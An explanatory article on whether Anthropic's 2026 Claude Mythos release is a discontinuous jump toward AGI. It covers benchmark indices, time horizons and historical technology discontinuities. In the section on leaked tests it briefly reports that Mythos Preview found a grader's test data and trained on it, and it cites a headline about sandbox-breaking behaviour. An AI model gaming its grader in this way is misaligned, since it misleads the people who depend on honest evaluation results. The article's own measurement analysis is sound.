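# Whether one AI model release can be a discontinuous jump toward AGI, and what that would mean for the safety debate

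## What a "step change" is, and why the question came up in 2026

In March 2026 a data leak revealed that the AI company Anthropic had finished training a model named Claude Mythos, which a spokesperson described to Fortune as "a step change". The phrase has no fixed measure, but companies and commentators use it for an unusually large improvement between models. It revived an old argument over whether AI progresses at a regular pace or whether a single model can break the trend. Some people also ask whether one model could bring artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive work, abruptly closer. If progress is regular, the people who test models and write rules for them can roughly anticipate new abilities and keep up, but a sudden jump could produce dangerous abilities before any tests or rules are ready.

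### From the leak to the public release

Beatrice Nolan (2026) broke the story in Fortune on 26 March, in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*. Close to 3,000 unpublished files connected with Anthropic's blog were in a data store that anyone could search, because the software Anthropic used to manage its website made uploaded files public by default. The company blamed "human error". One of the files was a draft announcement in which Anthropic claimed "dramatically higher scores" for the new model than for Claude Opus 4.6, its best model until then, on tests of coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity. Anthropic had sold its models in three sizes, Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and it presented the new model as a fourth, larger and more expensive than Opus. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) described two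 versions of the draft, one using the name Mythos and the other Capybara, which is why both names circulated for a while.

The spokesperson's statement to Fortune described "meaningful advances in reasoning, coding, and cybersecurity" and made the stronger claim of a step change, but gave no numbers for either. It also called the model the most capable Anthropic had built, which a company can say of almost any new flagship. According to The Decoder, Sam Altman, the head of rival company OpenAI, had similarly promised his staff a model that could "really accelerate the economy". Both companies were planning to sell shares to the public later that year, which is some reason to discount these descriptions.

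The official announcement on 7 April was more specific. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model, now named Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used software, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 others access for defensive security work, but did not plan to make the model generally available. On the same day it published a system card, a long document describing the model and the tests Anthropic ran on it. The *System Card* (2026) said that Mythos Preview "represents a larger jump in capabilities than most previous model releases", and that its gains were above the trend Anthropic had previously observed. Someone with the scores can check this claim, which makes it much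 more precise than "step change".

Others disagreed about the size of the advance, especially in cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) applied the phrase "step-change" to only one skill, building working attacks out of software flaws. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, chose the milder "a step up" and added that performance in this field was already improving rapidly; its summary appears in OODA Loop's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) set out the case of sceptics, who pointed to a range of cybersecurity tests on which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did as well as Mythos Preview. This comparison matters because the frontier, meaning the most capable models from all developers at a given time, can move smoothly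 even while one company's own models leap to catch up with it or pull ahead.

The public got a model of this class on 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 to vetted partners. The two share the same learned parameters, but Fable 5 has extra filters that detect requests in areas such as hacking and biology and pass them to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) quotes an Anthropic manager who attributed the release to greater confidence in these safeguards.

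Public access lasted three days. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic suspended both for all users because it could not reliably check nationality in real time. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government lifted the controls on 30 June and public access resumed the next day. Anthropic later released two upgrades, again as pairs of models. Version 5.1 came out on 1 September, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported, and version 5.2 on 9 November.

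Anthropic's wording had changed by June. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 placed the new model's ability to do AI research "on the expected trendline of improvement". This need not contradict the April claim, because Anthropic said users would find Mythos 5 comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger, and a trendline drawn after April may already include Mythos Preview.

### How developers make a model, and when it starts to exist

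Models like Claude are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength, called weights. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets the weights by repeatedly showing the network examples, measuring its errors and adjusting the weights to reduce them.

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing and code, and in the process it learns language, facts and a good deal of problem-solving. In post-training, developers turn this predictor into a useful assistant by showing it examples of good answers and by using reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a person or program scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. For a coding task,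 the scorer can run the code to see whether it works. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), earlier gains came largely from making models bigger and pretraining them on more data with more computing power, but since January 2025 a growing share has come from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer.

A model generation is, loosely, a new pretrained network and the versions a developer derives from it. The industry has no stricter definition, and product names are an unreliable guide. Anthropic describes Fable 5 as the start of its fifth generation, but Mythos Preview came out two months earlier with similar abilities and no number. The comparison that made headlines, between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, was also between a larger, more expensive model and a smaller one. Part of any gap between them therefore comes from the decision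 to build a larger model, and would exist even if training methods had not changed.

One model name can also cover several versions. Developers save snapshots, called checkpoints, during training, and scores differ between them. In May the UK institute tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. The newer version outperformed the one from April and completed a simulated cyberattack that no model had completed before (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

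All this makes it hard to say when an advance happened. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos widely on 24 February, after a 24-hour review of its behaviour. Outsiders learned that it existed on 26 March, saw test results on 7 April and could use a model of its class on 9 June, fifteen weeks after the staff. Safety and cost were two reasons for the delay. In the leaked draft, Anthropic described the model as very expensive to run and promised to make it more efficient before any general release. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens (chunks of text) and $125 per million output tokens; Mythos 5 and Fable 5 cost $10 and $50.

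A chart of model scores shows a gentler climb when plotted by release date than by date of first use. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 to the public in February, the same month its staff began using Mythos, so inside the company the improvement from one to the other took a few weeks at most. Customers waited about four months for it and got Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in the meantime.

### What a score can show

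Most claims about the size of an advance rest on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks on which researchers score models so that they can compare them. Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery test, for example, uses 1,829 published software vulnerabilities, and a model's score is the share it finds again. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that in November Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, found 81.3%.

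That improvement can be described as a gain of 8.3 percentage points, as about a tenth more vulnerabilities found, or as a 44% cut in the number missed. All three figures are correct, but each gives a different impression of how large the improvement is. The problem is worse on a saturated benchmark, where the best models already get nearly everything right, because there is no room for a large gain in points, however much better the next model is.

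Different tests of the same skill can also give different results. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) noted, citing a footnote, that Mythos 5.2 was roughly level with Opus 5.5 on Anthropic's other cybersecurity evaluations. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's discovery figures in the company's searches for bugs. On CVE Rediscovery, those two models were 11 points apart.

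The spread is even wider across skills. In the results table on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, Fable 5.2 beats Fable 5.1 by 4.6 points on one test of office work and by 37.3 points on a test of controlling simulated robots, so the release can look routine or like a leap depending on which test is cited. Researchers therefore often combine many benchmarks into a single index. This smooths out the oddities of individual tests, but an index has the same weakness as the tests in it, which is that high scores before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice.

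### Four things that the phrase runs together

People who say "step change" may mean that a model is much better than the one before it, that it is above the trend, that progress will be faster from now on, or that AGI is imminent. These are separate claims, and the first three are easiest to tell apart with numbers. Suppose a new model has come out every three months, and each has added two points to the best score on an index with no upper limit. The invented scores below are for the best model available at each date if that trend continues, and in three cases where something unusual happens in month 9.

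| Month | Old trend | Large improvement, on trend | One-off jump | Change of rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 102 | 100 | 102 | 102 |
| 6 | 104 | 100 | 104 | 104 |
| 9 | 106 | 106 | 112 | 108 |
| 12 | 108 | 108 | 114 | 112 |
| 15 | 110 | 110 | 116 | 116 |
| 18 | 112 | 112 | 118 | 120 |

In the large-improvement case, the developer releases nothing in months 3 and 6, then releases a model that is six points better. Customers are right to be impressed by three times the usual gain, but the score is exactly where the old trend would have put it.

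The one-off jump adds eight points at once. The old trend would have reached 112 only in month 18, so the model is nine months ahead of trend. Progress then returns to two points a quarter, and the lead stays at nine months. Researchers who study such breaks define a discontinuity as an advance that puts a measure of progress far above what its past trend predicted, and they size it by the time the old trend would have needed to catch up.

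The change of rate looks the least impressive at release. Its month-9 model gains four points, fewer than in either of the other cases, and is only three months ahead of trend. But every later model also gains four points, so the score matches the one-off jump by month 15. By month 18 it is a year ahead of the old trend, and the gap is still growing. A one-off jump and a change of rate can also happen together, in which case the score jumps and then rises faster than before.

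A press release about one model is not enough to tell whether the model is a large improvement on trend, a one-off jump above the trend, or the start of a faster rate of progress. An observer who knows the earlier scores and their dates can immediately tell whether the model is on trend or above it. Telling a one-off jump from a change of rate requires later models, and there were none in April 2026.

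AGI does not appear in the table because it is a level of ability, while the three terms that do are patterns in how ability changes. Adding it would mean choosing a score and defending the claim that a model above it matches people across most cognitive work, and there is no agreed definition of AGI on which to base that choice. If the threshold were 300, steady progress of two points a quarter would eventually reach it without a jump, while a model nine months ahead of trend would still be far below it. Anthropic made no claim about AGI in the statement that Fortune quoted. It called Mythos a "general purpose" model, but that term only means that a model handles many kinds of task, and it applied to much weaker systems years earlier.

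A jump could matter for AGI even if the model that made it fell well short, because a sufficiently capable model might speed up the research that produces its successors. A one-off jump would then raise the rate of progress. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this, which a model crosses if it helps compress two years of AI progress into one. In April the company concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed it and that the model's unusual gains had causes other than AI-accelerated research. It said it was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

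## How a jump is measured

*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a discontinuity as an advance far above its past trend. It was published by AI Impacts, a research project that has searched the history of technology for sudden leaps. To measure a discontinuity in years, a researcher extends the past trend to the date of the advance, subtracts the predicted score from the actual score, and divides the difference by the past yearly rate of improvement.

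AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an example in which the last record, set five years ago, was 600 units and the past rate of progress was two units a year. A new record of 800 units is 100 years' worth of progress at that rate. Five years have passed since the last record, so the discontinuity is 95 years. Because of this subtraction, a field that stands still for a century and then makes a century's worth of progress at once has no discontinuity.

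AI Impacts reported only discontinuities of at least ten years, which it called moderate or substantial, and labelled those of a hundred years or more "large". The definition itself has no minimum, and one of AI Impacts' illustrations is a discontinuity of a little over five years in computer chess in 2007. AI developers release new models every few months, so people who argue about AI releases do the same calculation in months.

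The method leaves out measures that start from zero, because the first step up from zero always counts as infinitely many years of progress. The number of Xootr scooters in the world, for example, went from zero to one on the first day of production. AI has many firsts like this, including a model completing a simulated cyberattack that no earlier model had completed. In these cases AI Impacts looks for a broader measure with a history, since an important new ability should also cause a jump in something people were already measuring.

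Much of the rest of the method depends on judgement. AI Impacts treated trends as linear or exponential unless they were very clearly something else, and leaned towards exponential in doubtful cases. It used the average rate between the first and last points of a period rather than a line of best fit, and required at least two earlier points. It kept the old trend after one surprisingly high point, and accepted that progress had moved to a faster rate only after two in a row.

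### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

The calculation needs a measure with a long history, and most AI benchmarks don't have one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) joins many short-lived benchmarks into one long series. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes a continuously updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

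The index uses item response theory, a method that education researchers developed to compare students who sat different exams. Each model has one unknown number, its capability *C*. Each benchmark has two, a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The formula that connects them, as given in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where e is a constant of about 2.718. If a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 50%. A more capable model should do better than that and a less capable one worse, along an S-shaped curve that flattens out near 0% and 100%.

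The slope sets how steep the curve is in the middle. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract pattern puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4 on Epoch's scale. A model has to gain about 35 points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models near its difficulty level sharply but is of little use for comparing models far above or below it.

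A program estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best reproduce all the recorded scores. This works because different models have taken some of the same tests. If one model has taken tests A and B and another has taken B and C, their scores on B show how the two models compare, which puts all three tests on the same scale. The original fit by Ho and colleagues covered 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores. The program doesn't use release dates or computing budgets, so any steady rise over time comes from the scores.

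Epoch's scale has arbitrary units, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, set at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. It has no top score. For every other model, Epoch reports a best estimate and a 90% interval, a range that should contain the true value nine times out of ten.

These intervals widen when few benchmarks are hard enough. On ARC-AGI, the formula predicts 48% for a model at 145 and 72% for a model at 150, an obvious difference. For models at 170 and 175, it predicts 99.4% and 99.8%. A few faulty questions would hide that difference, so a near-perfect score is compatible with a wide range of capabilities. Epoch therefore leaves out any model with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%. Anthropic had the same problem with its own version, the Anthropic ECI (AECI), which draws on about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Most of those benchmarks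 were too easy to measure Mythos Preview well, so its score was uncertain.

The index also assumes that one number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues found this a fair approximation, though several Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. A deeper objection concerns the spacing of the scale. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the scale as linear, so in theory a gain from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. According to *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, the intervals come from modelling assumptions, as they do with IQ, and the speed-up that several measures show in 2024 may be partly an artefact they share. If this is right, the models' ranking still holds, but any claim that progress has doubled in speed depends on the formula.

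### The slope ratio

The slope ratio compares the recent rate of progress with the earlier rate. A researcher fits one straight line to the scores before some date, the breakpoint, and another to the scores after it, then divides the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 1 means the rate has not changed.

Ho and colleagues used a program to find the breakpoint, which came out at April 2024. The rate of improvement on their scale was 0.352 units a year before that date and 0.689 after, a ratio of 1.95, just short of the 2 they had set as the threshold for an acceleration. On the rescaled public index, Epoch AI estimated about 8 points a year before the same date and 15 after. A later Epoch AI analysis split the models by type instead of by date, separating reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, from the rest, and found rates of 6 and 14 points a year.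 The two Epoch AI analyses cover nearly the same history, but the ratio is 1.9 when the models are split by date and 2.3 when they are split by type.

Anthropic computes the ratio only for its own models. It takes each model's best-scoring configuration, drops any model that did not beat its predecessors, and tries the breakpoint at each of the three releases before the newest. It also refits the index using only the data available at each past release, to check whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it first appears.

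That precaution is worthwhile because false alarms are common. Ho and colleagues tested their detector on simulated data. When the simulated rate of progress doubled, the detector detected the change within two to three months under moderate noise. When the rate did not change, it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. They recommend treating a detection as a reason to investigate further, not as proof.

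### Time horizons

METR, a research organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, measures capability in human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR first times skilled people on a collection of tasks, most of them in software. It then runs each model on every task, about eight times according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and fits a curve of the model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time. The model's horizon is the human time at which the curve passes through 50%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reports a horizon of 4 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, on METR's current suite of 228 tasks. A model with an eight-hour horizon may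 finish a task that takes people eight hours in far less time. People often misread the horizon as the time a model can work unattended, a mistake that *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) corrects.

Horizons have grown exponentially. Kwa and colleagues found that they had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) later revised its suite and got 196.5 days for the whole period but 130.8 days for models from 2023 on. Because growth is exponential, a gap between two horizons converts to time by counting doublings:

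months of progress = log₂(longer horizon / shorter horizon) × doubling time in months

The base-2 logarithm is the number of doublings, so a horizon eight times as long is three doublings, or 21 months at the seven-month rate. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies the same conversion to success rates. If a model now completes a task half the time, models should complete it 80% of the time after two doublings, or 14 months. The formula gives a model's lead over the trend only if the shorter horizon is the one the trend predicts for the model's release date. If the shorter horizon is the previous model's, the months between the two releases have to be subtracted from the result.

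The conversion also shows how uncertain a single measurement can be. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reported METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is 13 times the bottom, or 3.7 doublings. Even at the faster doubling time, that is about 16 months of progress, more than most of the jumps people argue about.

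### One set of releases, several answers

Suppose a developer releases a model every six months. The invented figures below give each model's time horizon and its score on an index like the ECI.

| Month | Index score | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 15 minutes |
| 6 | 106 | 30 minutes |
| 12 | 112 | 1 hour |
| 18 | 118 | 2 hours |
| 24 | 130 | 16 hours |

Until month 18 the index rises by one point a month and the horizon doubles every six months. The last model is plainly unusual, and these are the sizes that different calculations assign to it:

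| Calculation | Result for the month-24 model |
|---|---|
| Index, extending the old trend | 6 months ahead |
| Slope ratio, breakpoint at month 18 | 2.0 |
| Slope ratio, breakpoint at month 12 | 1.5 |
| Slope ratio, breakpoint at month 6 | 1.3 |
| Time horizon, exponential trend | 12 months ahead |
| Time horizon, linear trend | 11.5 years ahead |

The old trend would have reached 124 on the index in month 24. The model scored six points higher, which equals six months of progress at the old rate.

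The slope ratio in this example uses the average slope from the first to the last point of each stretch. From month 18 the index gains 12 points in six months, twice the old rate. From month 6 it gains 24 points in 18 months, only a third faster than the old rate, because that stretch also includes two ordinary releases. Only the next release can show whether this is a one-off jump or a change of rate. If the month-30 model scores 136, the developer is back to one point a month and the ratio at the month-18 breakpoint falls from 2.0 to 1.5. If it scores 142, the ratio stays at 2.0.

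The exponential trend predicts a four-hour horizon for month 24. The model's 16-hour horizon is four times that, or two doublings, which puts it 12 months ahead of the trend. This lead is twice the index result because the two measures cover different skills. A model that has improved more at long software tasks than at other tasks will look further ahead on time horizon than on a general index.

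The linear trend gives an absurd answer. From month 0 to month 18 the horizon grew by an hour and 45 minutes, a little under six minutes a month. At that pace the extra 14 hours would take 144 months. They took six, which puts the model 11.5 years ahead, past AI Impacts' ten-year cut-off. AI Impacts' rules would prevent this by requiring an exponential, since the earlier points clearly curve upwards. But the example shows that a "ten-year discontinuity" can come entirely from the choice of curve.

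### What can create or hide a jump

**Saturation.** A benchmark hides jumps once models solve nearly all of its tasks. Saturation can make time horizon estimates too high or too low, because models fail too few tasks to constrain the top of the fitted curve. METR (2026) found that its results became more sensitive to analysis choices as models solved more of its task suite. Correcting one modelling mistake cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less, so part of an apparent speed-up had come from the mistake. *The Customer Is the Builder* follows METR's rule and leaves models with horizons above 16 hours out of its trend. By November 2026, METR had published an update titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

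**Leaked tests and cheating.** A benchmark can show a jump that didn't happen if a model cheats on the test, or if its training included the questions or very similar tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's suite had only about 14 tasks a few hours long, and that public documentation described such tasks individually. A developer could commission training data to match and raise its model's measured horizon with no comparable gain elsewhere. Models sometimes cheat during the test itself. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview was supposed to build a forecasting model, but it found the grader's test data and trained on that. Anthropic threw out the affected runs and had people check every top score by hand.

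A jump can be measured against one developer's earlier models or against the best model from any developer, and the results can differ. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 150.0 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 155.0 ten weeks later. That gain is nearly twice what the frontier's trend of 14 points a year would add in ten weeks, so a chart of Anthropic's models alone shows a fair-sized jump. The frontier did not move, because OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 155.1 in December. A jump within one company's models matters to its safety staff, who have to test those models even if a competitor reached that level first, but it is poor evidence that AI as a whole has jumped.

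Dating a model two months earlier puts it two months further ahead of any trend. Nine weeks passed between Anthropic's first published results for Mythos Preview and the public release of a model of its class. At 14 points a year on the ECI, that gap amounts to 2.4 points. An announced but unreleased model should therefore not be compared with a trend line made of public releases.

When developers release models more often, new records come more often, and a method that weighs every record equally can mistake this for faster progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) checks its results by filling in a value for every day between records, so that periods with many records do not count for more.

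A short trend makes a jump hard to identify, because many curves fit four or five earlier points about equally well, and each predicts something different for the next model. AI Impacts labelled a discontinuity "robust" when a researcher judged it a clear break from an established trend rather than a departure from an uncertain one. Epoch AI compared eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each to the early data, tested it on what came next, and repeated this as the data grew. On three of its four measures, the best predictor was two separate lines, with a jump between them and a steeper slope on the second. Several smoothly accelerating curves, on which no single model is a jump, also did well.

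*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that the time-horizon data fit trends of different shapes. The same problem arises outside AI. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* found 17 discontinuities of ten or more years of progress in two records of warship size when it assumed linear or exponential growth, but none when it used a hyperbola, a curve whose growth rate keeps rising.

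### GPT-5 and the choice of baseline

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. After GPT-4, many people had used the name "GPT-5" to mean the next great leap, and a good number of them were disappointed. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, judged in its newsletter that GPT-5 looked like a step change compared with GPT-4 at its 2023 launch, but was not one compared with competing systems or OpenAI's own recent models. OpenAI had released a series of improved models in between, and GPT-5 combined their improvements.

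Epoch AI's scores show how much the baseline matters. The last row extends the older, slower trend of non-reasoning models to GPT-5's release date.

| Baseline | ECI | GPT-5 (150.0) compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 126.2 | +23.8 |
| o3, April 2025 | 147.1 | +2.9 |
| o3-pro, June 2025 | 147.5 | +2.5 |
| Trend of reasoning models, 7 August 2025 | 150.1 | −0.1 |
| Trend of non-reasoning models, extended | 138.4 | +11.6 |

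The first three rows compare GPT-5 with other models, so they show only how much better it was. The gain of nearly 24 points is huge but took 29 months, while the gain of 2.5 points is small and took two months. The last two rows compare GPT-5 with trends, which helps show whether there was a jump. GPT-5 arrived on schedule by the reasoning-model trend but almost two years early by the older trend.

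The reasoning-model trend is the better baseline. Five reasoning models set records on the index before GPT-5, so the new rate was well established by AI Impacts' rule, which accepts a faster trend after two high points in a row. Extending the average rate between the first and last of those five models gives 149.8 for 7 August 2025, almost exactly what GPT-5 scored. The match therefore doesn't depend on hindsight, although Epoch AI drew its own trend line using models from as late as June 2026.

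Time horizons give a less clear result, because it depends on which trend is used. Lee gives rounded horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5, a 45-fold increase, or about five and a half doublings. At METR's doubling time for the whole period since 2019, that increase would take 35 months. The models were released 29 months apart, so GPT-5 was about six months ahead of the trend. At the doubling time for models since 2023, the increase would take less than 24 months, so GPT-5 was about five months behind.

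## How often technologies have jumped, and whether they were black swans

GPT-5 arrived close to its trend, but some other technologies arrived centuries ahead of theirs. AI Impacts looked for such cases to estimate roughly how likely AI is to make a similar leap. Its researchers drew on their own knowledge, searched online and offered the public a bounty for suggestions. For each candidate they looked for a measure with a recorded history, such as the length of the longest bridge span. They collected data on 38 trends in 21 areas, from pyramids to particle accelerators. Because they were looking for jumps, they treat their results as a loose upper bound on how often technologies in general jump.

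Twenty of the 38 trends contained at least one discontinuity of ten years or more, and there were 88 in all. Many of these depend on sparse or noisy records, but 14, in 12 of the trends, were both robust and worth a century or more. Ten events had caused them. Katja Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, goes through them one by one:

| Year | Event | Measure | Years of progress at once |
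|---|---|---|---|
| c. 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser, Egypt | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| 1858 | SS Great Eastern, a British steamship | Ship size | about 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a 140-character message | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a 140-character message | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun, a German artillery piece | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
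| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge, New York | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| 1945 | First nuclear weapons | Explosive power by weight | about 7,000 |
| 1957 | First intercontinental missile | Speed of sending a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| 1987 | The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

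Several of these were not much use at the time. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled the cargo holds, and it ran at a loss for years before a new owner used it to lay the second telegraph cable. The first cable worked for about a month and took 16 hours to transmit a 98-word message, so a ship was still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air, when the previous record was about one mile, but the shells were small and the gun could not reliably hit anything smaller than a city.

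Among the trends AI Impacts studied, the 16 that tracked a feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, and the other 22 averaged 0.7. None of the six trends that tracked how well a product did its main job had a discontinuity of a century or more. This may be because people keep making small improvements to the measures they care about, which leaves less room for a big one. Six trends are too few to prove this, but if it is right, jumps should be more common on single AI benchmarks than in general usefulness. AI Impacts also looked at two AI trends, the ratings of chess programs and the error rate in a yearly image-recognition contest, and found no discontinuity of ten years in either, though the image-recognition trend had only two years of earlier results.

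### What the rates mean

The study's best-known figure is that a trend had, on average, a 0.1% chance per year of a clear jump worth a century or more of progress. Such jumps also accounted for 1.4% of new data points and for 14% of all the progress in the average trend. These figures are compatible because a trend could go for centuries without a jump and then gain more than a century's progress in a day. The 0.1% is the better starting point for estimating whether a jump will come next year, and the 14% for estimating how much of the progress over a long period will come from jumps. The yearly figure also depends on how the researchers average. Pooling all the years of all the trends gives about 0.02%, largely because a few trends include thousands of years with poor records.

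Jumps also tended to come with faster growth afterwards. Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those 15 a sharp change coincided with a discontinuity. If that relationship is real, a jump is a reason to expect more fast progress, and one-off jumps with no change of rate are less common. Grace called this a quick observation that somebody should check before relying on it. Some of the overlap may come from the method, because the researchers judged by eye where a new trend began, and a point far above the old line is a natural place to draw the break.

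### A sample that nobody picked for its jumps

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology. He read about each, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged whether its progress had included a discontinuity. He thought that 19 had one, 13 might have had one and 18 probably did not. He judged that 12 of the 50 (24%) had a big discontinuity: aviation, nuclear weapons, petroleum, printing, spaceflight, rockets, aluminium production, radar, radio, the automobile, transistors and PCR, a method of copying DNA.

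Sempere used a looser standard for "big" than AI Impacts used for its century-sized jumps. He guessed that closer study would confirm a third of the 12 by the stricter standard, or four technologies in 50, which he rounded up to about 10%. For a yearly rate, he measured the time to a technology's first big discontinuity, starting from 1750 or from the technology's beginning if that was later. The average was 88 years, or roughly 1% a year for a technology that has a jump at all. Multiplying 10% by 1% gives 0.1% a year, the same as AI Impacts' figure.

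The match is less impressive than it looks, because it depends on the starting date chosen. When Sempere counted from the first mention of each technology, which for some was thousands of years ago, the average wait was 1,055 years and the rate was a tenth as high.

Sempere then adjusted the estimate for AI. He gave a 30% chance of a large and clear jump at some point, and a 2% chance per year if AI is a technology that jumps. Together these give 0.6% a year, six times his general rate. He acknowledged that he drew the numbers from his experience as a forecaster rather than deriving them, and that he expected more thought to change them. He raised the estimate partly because of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, which he considered a possible discontinuity. Others replied that GPT-3 had continued an existing trend towards larger models and budgets.

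Critics also questioned his sample. It rests on one person's reading, and Sempere suspected that someone interested in discontinuities would see too many of them. AI Impacts had examined eight of the same technologies. Sempere had marked seven of these as plausibly big and the eighth as a medium "maybe", but AI Impacts had confirmed only three. That is close to the one-third he assumed, though eight cases are too few to be strong evidence.

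Another criticism was that the list mixes broad headings such as robotics with narrow ones such as condoms, and a broad heading has more chances to contain a jump. Sempere split the list and found big discontinuities in 24% of each group, and medium ones in 29% of the broad headings and 10% of the narrow ones. AI is a very broad heading, so a jump within it could be a better program for diagnosing cancer, which would have little bearing on whether AI as a whole was about to become dangerous.

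### Nuclear weapons

Engineers rate an explosive by how many kilograms of TNT it takes to match one kilogram of it. Over about a thousand years, starting with early gunpowder, this rating rose from around 0.5 to around 2, doubling about every 500 years. The first nuclear weapons had a rating of about 4,500, which is about eleven more doublings and puts them roughly 5,600 years ahead of trend. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* used fuller data and estimated around 7,000 years, or more than 3,000 with other ways of drawing the trend.

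Nuclear weapons were not a jump in cost-effectiveness. In 2014 dollars, a ton of TNT cost about $10,500 in 1920, and enough ammonium nitrate, a cheaper explosive, to match it cost about $5,600. The nuclear bombs that the United States had built by 1946 cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, counting only the cost of making one more bomb. Spreading the cost of the whole Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that developed them, over the first nine bombs raises the figure to $111,000.

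The evidence is thin. The cost of one more bomb comes from a remark the pilot of the Nagasaki mission reportedly made to an admiral before take-off, and the 1920 prices cover only the explosive, not the rest of a conventional bomb. Still, the evidence shows no sudden gain in cost-effectiveness. Nuclear weapons became more cost-effective later, if AI Impacts' very rough figure of $400 a ton for weapons the US planned in 2013 is anywhere near right.

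AI Impacts doubts that the chain reaction, the usual explanation, accounts for the size of the jump. It points to the enormous gap in energy released between nuclear and chemical reactions.

Both measures are reasonable. A treasury deciding how to spend a weapons budget in 1946 would have seen no breakthrough, but a city's air defences faced a new problem, because one aircraft could now do damage that had previously taken a large fleet.

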